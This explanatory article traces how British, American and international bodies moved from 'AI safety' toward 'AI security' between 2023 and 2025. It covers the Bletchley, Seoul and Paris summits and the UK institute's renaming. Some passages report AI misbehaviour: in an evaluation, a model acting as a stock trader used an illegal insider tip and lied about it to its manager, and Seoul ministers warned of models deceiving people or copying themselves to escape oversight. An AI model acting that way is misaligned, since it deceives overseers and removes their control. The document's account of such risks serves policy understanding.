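# How governments moved away from the term "AI safety" after 2024

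## What governments meant by "AI safety" up to 2024

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers had used the phrase for years before governments took it up in 2023. That November, Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States each announced an "AI Safety Institute", a public body to test the most capable AI models. A year later, nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes and offices in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

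Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the Network also changed its name in December. By late 2026 the US executive branch had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Whether these changes mean that governments lost interest in safety depends on which parts of the broad earlier meaning of "AI safety" they gave up.

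### Accidents and attackers

Engineers ordinarily use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To guard against noise, she adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. If Bob computes a different number, he knows that the message arrived damaged. But an attacker who changes the message can compute a new checksum to match. To guard against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Likewise, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but open to hackers, and a medical system can keep its data secure but be unsafe because it is biased.

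Safety engineers can often estimate from past failures how likely the next one is, but the past is less useful to security engineers because attackers adapt. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million times. Older industries therefore treat safety and security separately. Diplomats negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, for example, and each has its own law and its own rules for sharing information.

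The two papers draw the line between safety and security in different places, though. Lin and colleagues go by intent. Qi and colleagues also consider intent, but they start from what needs protecting. For them, safety protects the outside world from harm by the system, and security protects the system from harm by outsiders. The two approaches classify most cases the same way, but they can differ on misuse. If a chatbot with no safeguards helps someone make a pathogen, the harm is deliberate, which points to security. But nobody has broken into anything, and the victims are members of the public, which points to safety.

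*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the UK's institute, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. The paper defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or to leak information about them. The new institute was to cover both. British and American officials later used "security" for all severe risks, making it the broader term.

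Researchers had no settled meaning of "AI safety" for governments to adopt. According to Lin and colleagues, the term in the mid-2000s mostly concerned hypothetical future systems at least as capable as humans, and how to keep them beneficial and under control. The well-known 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shifted attention to accidents in machine learning and treated security as a neighbouring field. After that, the term came to cover malicious use too. Qi and colleagues found that some researchers classify attacks on AI models as a safety issue, and that some security specialists regard all of AI safety as part of security.

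The distinction between safety and security is often hard to express outside English. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy (2025), notes that English is one of the few languages with separate words for the two. German uses *Sicherheit* for both. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but their meanings swap between industries. A *Glossary* from the engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur uses *sûreté* for protection against malicious acts, except in the phrase for nuclear safety. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents and *sécurité* means stopping theft and sabotage, according to *Safety-Security*, by the software vendor Codra.

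The Chinese term *anquan* has had the largest political consequences. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) explains that it can refer to catastrophic risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or control of politically sensitive content. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations, largely to control content. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety". Sheehan inferred from the neighbouring items, which included food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, that the Party meant large-scale public dangers, but it was unclear to him which ones.

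### Three contents under one word

Five sets of texts, from October 2023 to November 2024, give the best evidence of what governments meant. The earliest is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The summit opened at Bletchley two days after Biden signed the order. There, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The British founding paper came out as the summit closed.

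A second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration, a statement of intent on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian government reprinted all three as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed none of them. The last text is the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which its members issued in San Francisco on 21 November. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, described the accompanying projects in a fact sheet on the Network's founding, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024).

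Three kinds of concern run through these texts, and they did not all have the same relation to the word "safety".

| Text | Severe misuse and loss of control | Bias and fairness | False or synthetic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Under "safe and secure" | A separate principle, on equity and civil rights | Under "safe and secure" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Particular safety risks" | In a list beside "safety" | A separate concern, and a risk that frontier AI may amplify |
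| British founding paper, November 2023 | Under safety | Under safety | Under safety |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | Under "Safety" | Not named; "inclusivity" is a separate goal | Not named |
| Network launch, November 2024 | Not named in the mission statement | Not named in the mission statement | Subject of a joint research agenda |

Severe misuse and loss of control were the risks most firmly included in "AI safety". At Bletchley, the signatories linked "particular safety risks" to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They said these risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The ministers in Seoul were more specific. They said a model could pose a severe risk if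 it meaningfully helped non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

Biden's order addressed the same two worries by creating a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". This covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data and can be used across many fields. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that they perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber-attacks; and evading human control through deception. The order also invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on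 industrial supply for national defence.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to require developers of models in this category to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Until NIST issued guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, a list that did not include bias.

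It was less clear whether "AI safety" included bias and fairness. The UK government clearly included them. Its institute's founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for, and *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), a government press release, described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The US government mostly treated them as a separate subject. Biden's order made equity and civil rights a separate principle alongside "safe and secure", although its definition of red-teaming does mention discriminatory outputs. The Bletchley declaration named fairness, bias mitigation and safety as separate items in a long list.

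The words "bias" and "fairness" no longer appeared in any of the three texts from Seoul. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and what remained of the fairness agenda went under inclusivity, which covered sharing the benefits of AI, protecting vulnerable groups and closing digital divides. The Network's members instead used "inclusion" to mean the participation of more countries in the science of testing. Some of the narrowing that people later associated with 2025 was therefore already under way in May 2024, among governments that still used the word "safety" freely.

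From the start, "AI safety" covered several kinds of harm from false or synthetic content. In 2023 the worry was largely about public life. The British paper warned that realistic but false material could reduce trust in information, and Biden promised labelling so that Americans could tell when AI had generated something. A year later, when the Network made synthetic content its first joint research subject, the US departments named child sexual abuse material, sexual images of people without their consent, fraud and impersonation. Those harms are much less contentious than "disinformation", which requires a government to judge what is true. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to the work, including $3.8 million from the US aid agency for a broader programme abroad and $1.8 million a year from South Korea.

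### The first institutes

The name "AI Safety Institute" was the British body's third in seven months. The government announced it in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million (Computer Weekly, *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*). On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its progress report that day said the new name reflected the "potentially significant frontier risks" of more capable systems, and gave advances in software writing and biology as examples (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). On 2 November it became the AI Safety Institute, and its work narrowed. The institute kept the research and testing, while the Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, stayed with the science ministry.

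National security was part of the UK's AI safety work well before the word "security" appeared in the institute's name. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and a deputy national security adviser, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The UK government argued that only governments could run tests on national security questions, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

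The UK AI Safety Institute was not a regulator and had no power to compel anyone. It would not certify a system as "safe", and companies remained responsible for their own release decisions. Its work depended on access to their models. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access", and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. The institute's review, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that worked with it to test their most advanced models.

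The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute's tests. Staff ran automated question sets, had experts try to break models' safeguards, compared what a would-be attacker could do using a model with what they could do using ordinary web search, and tested models as agents that carried out plans with little supervision. One project asked successive language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In another, which the firm Apollo Research built, a model acting as a stock trader under pressure used an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its simulated manager.

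The same document describes a study of bias in which the institute invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The institute had prepared these early results as demonstrations for the summit and did not present them as robust research. The experiment would seem out of place in a government security body, but in early 2024 it fit naturally alongside the work on cyber-attacks.

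Even so, priorities were narrowing. The founding paper had listed persuasion and large-scale disinformation among the misuse risks to test. By February 2024 the misuse work had two streams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and the other on cyber offence. A separate team under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield still worked on societal impacts.

The American institute's early work reflected its origins in a standards agency. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department announced the institute at Bletchley on 1 November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The next day, NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and other groups to join a consortium to develop ways of measuring AI. It sought expertise in areas including "responsible AI", explainability, economic analysis and "socio-technical methodologies", which study a system together with the people around it. Members would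 sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which NIST reworded in 2025. Their contributions were to "enable safe and trustworthy" AI systems, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2023).

Testing before release took longer to arrange. On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major new models before and after their release. Under the agreements, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the institute would also work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests, but letting government staff test a model was voluntary.

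By the time the Network launched, the American institute was doing security work. It led a new taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought in the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. The taskforce's work included nuclear and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. In the Network's own, more modest first exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, invented answers and abilities in several languages, but not on severe misuse or loss of control. The main aim was to find out how small differences in method change the results.

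Some people objected to using one term for so much work. Qi and colleagues mention a panel, convened by the US National AI Advisory Committee, that hotly debated the scope of the American institute. Some speakers disliked the expanding definitions of AI safety, and others replied that the institute could not meet its safety aims without a wide scope. Governments had little reason to settle the argument, since they wanted all three kinds of work. But the three did not depend on one another. In London, bias was studied by a different team from the one that ran tests for weapons and cyber-attacks, and in Washington, Biden's order had a separate principle for equity. A later government could therefore drop one kind of work and keep another without redesigning the institute.

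## January and February 2025: a revoked order and the Paris AI Action Summit

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Biden's order opened with AI's "promise and peril" and argued that the country had to reduce the risks to enjoy the benefits. Trump's order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It did not mention risks from AI. The only problem it identified was the government's own earlier policies, which it called "barriers to American AI innovation", and it used the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's revoked order.

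Both presidents objected to bias, but they meant almost opposite things by it. Biden was worried about systems that discriminate against people, for instance by race or sex. Trump's order calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the developers mainly suspected of such bias were those who had tried to make their models more inclusive. The Trump administration could therefore see bias in a measure that the Biden administration might have welcomed as a correction for it.

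The new order did not cancel everything agencies had done under the old one. Trump told three White House advisers to review all of it, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the policy of dominance, so much depended on what officials considered a conflict. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an "AI Action Plan". The order does not name the US AI Safety Institute, which kept its name until June.

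### How France chose "Action"

The Paris summit had its new title before Trump was elected, so the title could not have been a response to the order he signed less than three weeks before the summit opened. The Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, as reprinted by the Australian government, already mentioned "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The US election was then more than five months away, and Biden was still running.

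Safety's smaller role at the Paris summit also dates from that spring, when French officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that safety would be only one of five topics. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* predicted that safety might shrink to one part of a discussion about governance.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the name in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July. She said the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". The hosts chose "action" because, after two summits, they wanted to show "that you're not just meeting to meet". Bouverot thought governments had collected enough voluntary commitments from companies. She also doubted that red-teaming or frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens,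 and preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change.

Testing remained part of Bouverot's plan. She wanted the summit to review what companies had already promised and move towards technical standards, with companies publishing how well they met them. Each country would keep its national security tests confidential, but she thought results on matters such as privacy or a model's command of Spanish should be public. The plan was modest on safety but stricter than Seoul's in one respect, since nobody had been checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments.

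Like the French, Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, had found the Bletchley agenda too remote from daily life. In a speech in London at the time of that summit, she described an elderly man who loses his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Bouverot later said that France had not caused the change in the global discussion but was happy with it.

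### Where safety stood in the programme

On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit, Bouverot appeared before the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house. The committee's chairman listed the summit's five themes as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). Safety fell under trustworthy AI, a theme that *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) describes as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul discussions but no longer the "central pillar" of the event.

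Bouverot told the deputies she wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also had an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. One deputy, from the far-right National Rally, pointed out that a session title used the word "efficient" shortly after Trump put Elon Musk in charge of government efficiency. Bouverot answered that the organisers had chosen the titles well over a fortnight earlier, and not for political reasons.

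Macron's speech at the end of the first day was mostly a pitch to investors. According to the official text, *Déclaration* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, promised to go "faster and faster", and said that France and Europe would simplify their rules. Data centres would be built the way Notre-Dame cathedral had been rebuilt on schedule, with streamlined procedures and one person in charge. He promised to protect copyright and children and left "smart regulation" for the next day's talks with other leaders, but did not mention AI safety.

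The summit did have a major safety document to discuss, the first full International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and an interim version had appeared in time for Seoul. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of about 100 experts who wrote it. The report reviewed research on what general-purpose AI could do, its risks and how developers might reduce them, but made no policy recommendations.

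The International AI Safety Report defined "safety" broadly, covering malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions included both biased outputs and loss of control. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The systemic risks included labour market upheaval, the concentration of the industry in a few companies, and environmental damage, all of which were also on the French agenda for the summit.

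The summit's organisers gave safety little room. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a discussion of the International AI Safety Report "relegated to a back room". Participating organisations hastily arranged talks on new security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish those frameworks in time for Paris, but the official programme included no follow-up, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

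Both RUSI articles are by people who wanted more attention to safety. The *AI Action Summit report* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, is more sympathetic to the summit, but it also finds Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with the event. The ITU report credits the organisers with a "more pragmatic approach to safety", based on "tools not rules". The contrast is odd, because Bengio's report recommended no rules. It was fairer to criticise the report's length, as a former Chinese ambassador to Britain did when he suggested the verdict "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

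Ministers in Seoul had also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, the points at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without extra protection. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the French summit, according to a British government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to produce them. Bouverot's July plan to take stock of earlier promises had also largely disappeared.

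### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke on the second day, 11 February. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said near the start, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago." He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He made four main points (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025): American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American workers should benefit from it.

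Vance largely offered industrial policy in place of safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He objected to European law in particular. He argued that the EU's data protection law made small firms choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of huge fines, and that some blocked European users instead.

He also questioned the motives of those who ask for safety rules. He said they were very often companies that already led the market, and that governments should ask whether such a rule would help the public or the company. That is a reasonable question when a large company asks for a rule, because a fixed compliance cost hurts a start-up more. But a company's motive doesn't show whether a given risk is real, and the question does not apply to academics such as Bengio.

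Trump's order had given no examples of bias, but Vance did. He complained of image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He then tied bias to censorship, saying that stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation was "something quite different" from protecting a child from a predator online. Vance treated government efforts against misinformation as a threat in themselves, whereas in 2023 the British government had listed both bias and misinformation among the harms that its safety institute would study.

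Vance took security much more seriously. He said authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda. The administration would protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He accepted that AI could be dangerous, and closed by comparing it to weapons like the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which he had held in Paris. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands".

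That comparison covers hostile governments well, but not a system that its own operators cannot control, a possibility Vance did not raise. He also did not mention terrorists or other small groups using AI to make biological weapons, which had been a main concern at Seoul. He said that "focus matters" and that not every worry about safety would "go out the window", but he did not specify which concerns should stay.

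Supporters saw Vance's speech as a change of direction for the whole world. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised his vision of "permissionless innovation", in which companies can launch products without asking a regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "three-way rift" between a hands-off America, a strictly regulating Europe and a China expanding through state-backed companies. Macron, the summit's host, had told investors "Let's rush" the evening before, so he and Vance were closer than that description suggests, at least on how fast to build AI.

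### The statement and the two refusals

The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments already had the text of the summit's final statement on 7 February, four days before Vance spoke, so it was not a response to him. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The countries included China, which had signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, and India, which co-chaired the summit.

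The signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. They announced a platform and incubator for public interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

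The countries that signed the summit statement kept the word "safety". They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", said its benefits depended on "advancing Trust and Safety", and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety. But the statement does not mention biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, and it only "notes" the voluntary commitments companies had made. The only risk the signatories specifically promised to keep addressing under the heading of safety was the risk to "information integrity", and work on that is close to the kind of government work Vance had just attacked. Signatories and non-signatories thus kept different parts of the old safety agenda.

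The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. Washington published no formal explanation. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech, but he said that international rules should foster AI "rather than strangle" it. His administration would also have found it hard to endorse a text that promotes gender equality, sustainable development and a UN dialogue on AI governance. This is an inference from what American officials were saying at the time, and it may not be the whole reason.

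Britain gave a different reason for not signing. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. However, the spokesperson said the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or do enough to address the "harder questions" about national security. The Prime Minister's spokesperson denied knowing why the Americans had refused. Many observers still suspected that Britain was following the United States, and the timing makes that hard to dismiss. But Britain's stated objection was that the text did too little on security, and three days later the government added "security" to the name of its AI institute.

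### The critics and the organisers

Safety researchers thought the summit had wasted a chance. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that the science showed major risks on a timescale that "requires world leaders to take them much more seriously". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, accused the hosts of "entirely" ignoring the promises made at Seoul in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

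Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with them. He called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for "greater focus and urgency". He also warned of growing "security risks", a term he used for both the misuse of AI by non-state groups and the dangers of powerful systems acting on their own. Governments at Bletchley had called the same two dangers "safety risks".

The organisers largely repeated the defence Bouverot had given the previous July, that people needed to see what AI could do for them and that earlier summits had produced promises rather than results. Some participants were less gloomy than the researchers. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening", even if the official programme brought no tangible progress.

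Others thought the summit had been right to push extreme risks aside. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* called these risks far-fetched and criticized the Seoul summit for neglecting almost every other concern. It even presented the American and British refusals to sign as a missed opportunity, because signing could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks". That argument is stronger against predictions of human extinction than against the whole safety agenda. Bengio's report also covered fraud, biased systems and job losses, so the French case for discussing present-day problems was no reason to put the report in a back room.

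## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Axios (2025) had reported the news a day earlier, with a statement from Kyle calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Kyle explained the change in a press release and a speech on the 14th, and again on 24 February in a letter to a committee of MPs and a written statement to Parliament. The four texts overlap heavily, but they differ on how much the institute was changing and on whether "security" includes the danger of people losing control of AI systems.

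### The press release

Journalists relied mostly on the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In it, the government said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyber-attacks had been the institute's two misuse subjects since early 2024, chosen because they could do large-scale harm. Fraud and child sexual abuse are police matters, so "security" now covered crime as well as national defence, a much wider meaning than the institute's founding paper had given "AI security".

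The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would research, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The government was already planning to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for making such images.

The government also promised more work with defence and intelligence bodies, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research organisation), the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Such ties dated back to at least 2023, when the director of GCHQ sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, took the defence partnership as a sign of interest in military uses of AI, but Kyle wrote only about assessing what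 advanced models can do.

The renamed institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of its remit since 2023, but excluding freedom of speech was odder because the institute's 2024 plan for evaluations had not included it. The nearest subject in the founding paper was disinformation, and in Paris Vance had just attacked government efforts against misinformation. The government did not explain why it mentioned freedom of speech, but it probably did so to reassure people who shared Vance's view. The press release did not mention misinformation, though some work on false content continued under the heading of crime, in the form of work on deepfake fraud and AI-made abuse images.

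In its press release, the government used "safety" only in the institute's old name but mentioned growth repeatedly. It expected the "revitalised" institute to raise public confidence in AI, so that more of the economy would adopt it and "put more money in people's pockets". Kyle argued similarly in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it. He had not simply copied Washington's position, since much the same idea had underpinned Biden's order but not Trump's.

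The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, which Kyle and Dario Amodei had signed the day before. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and has no legal force. It deals mainly with using AI to help citizens find government information and services, and also covers scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. One clause commits the two sides to continue their research with the institute on the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems. The department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers.

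The institute is part of the department that signed this agreement, so the department was testing Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities while also hoping to use them in public services. It now had a reason to want the company's products to succeed, although the memorandum gives Anthropic no influence over the tests.

### "Won't change" and "renewed focus"

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". The government had just announced a new team and ruled out a subject the institute had studied, and it ended the release by calling the news a "reset". Both of Kyle's statements could be true if the institute was already doing mostly security work and would now do little else, but the new team and the excluded subject suggest that its work would change.

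Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its founding, stressed continuity more strongly, saying that its focus "from the start has been on security" and that it had built a team of scientists to evaluate serious risks to the public.

On 14 February the government said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI. Ten days later it also stressed continuity. In the written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that national security would "continue to be a driving principle", alongside protection from crime, and that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

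| Text | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of control | Change or continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus" on them | Not mentioned | A "reset", but the work "won't change" |
| Munich speech, 14 February | Staff are not looking into free speech or deciding what counts as bias | "Would be catastrophic" | The name matches what most people would expect |
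| Letter to MPs, 24 February | The institute "will not focus" on them; the department deals with them elsewhere | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The name "better reflects" the focus |
| Written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them; the department deals with them elsewhere | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | "Priorities they have always focussed on" |

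In Munich, Kyle also told the institute to take "a leading role" in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He probably had Chinese models in mind, because he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and had earlier mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry that winter. The institute had already said in 2024 that it would consider openly released systems. At that time it aimed to publish a selection of its results, subject to commercial and national security limits. Kyle now said that the government could not discuss the results of these tests publicly but would share them with allies.

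### Whether the institute had worked on bias

The UK AI Safety Institute had published research on bias. Besides the experiment on career advice for teenagers, it described a study of image generators in February 2024. Its staff repeated an earlier academic study, using the same prompts on a wider variety of newer models, and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better pictures, but the stereotypes remained. When the researchers asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

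Ministers had asked for this kind of work. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in 2023, the UK government said the institute would give regulators and policymakers tools, such as the ability to check training data for bias. Meyer (2025) adds in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, including the possibility that AI could reinforce biases when transport or emergency services use it.

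Hogarth's account still has some support. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government said that the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control, and that existing efforts elsewhere were best placed to deal with bias and misinformation. But that plan was only for the summit, and the government gave the institute a broader remit the same week. By early 2024 the institute was also planning to move its societal research towards AI's effects on people's psychology and beliefs.

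Some critics also thought the institute's focus had always been narrow. Ayesha Bhatti, head of digital policy for the UK and EU at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government was "doubling down" on an existing focus on narrow risks. Bhatti wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations use AI.

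Security was the institute's main concern from early on, but its work also covered bias. Kyle's written statement said the work "doesn't centre on" bias, which fits this history fairly well. His claim about what the team's priorities had "always" been is harder to defend, because bias was the subject of one of the three case studies in the institute's first long account of its evaluations.

In Munich Kyle also explained the exclusion. The institute's staff, he said, "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they are scientists and not politicians. A test for bias does need a standard. In the career experiment, the researchers treated it as a fault if a model's advice depended on what a teenager's parents did for a living, though someone could argue that a careers adviser should take family income into account. But the researchers could measure how much the advice changed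 and leave ministers to decide whether the change was unfair. Tests for weapons and cyber-attacks need similar judgements, since someone has to decide how much help from a model is too much.

The exclusion drew the sharpest criticism. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, a Press Association report, contrasted Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" with the institute's existing remit, which covered the wider effects of AI on society as well as crime and security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. If he is right, the exclusion could damage the public confidence the government was counting on for growth.

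Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told the Press Association that if the government stopped looking at the data used to train models, it risked leaving "critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms". The government had announced in 2023 that checking training data would be one of the institute's jobs.

Meyer asked the government who would monitor AI bias once the institute stopped, and had received no reply when Fortune published the story. Kyle (2025) answered the question on 24 February in his letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination. He also mentioned its work on AI assurance, meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly.

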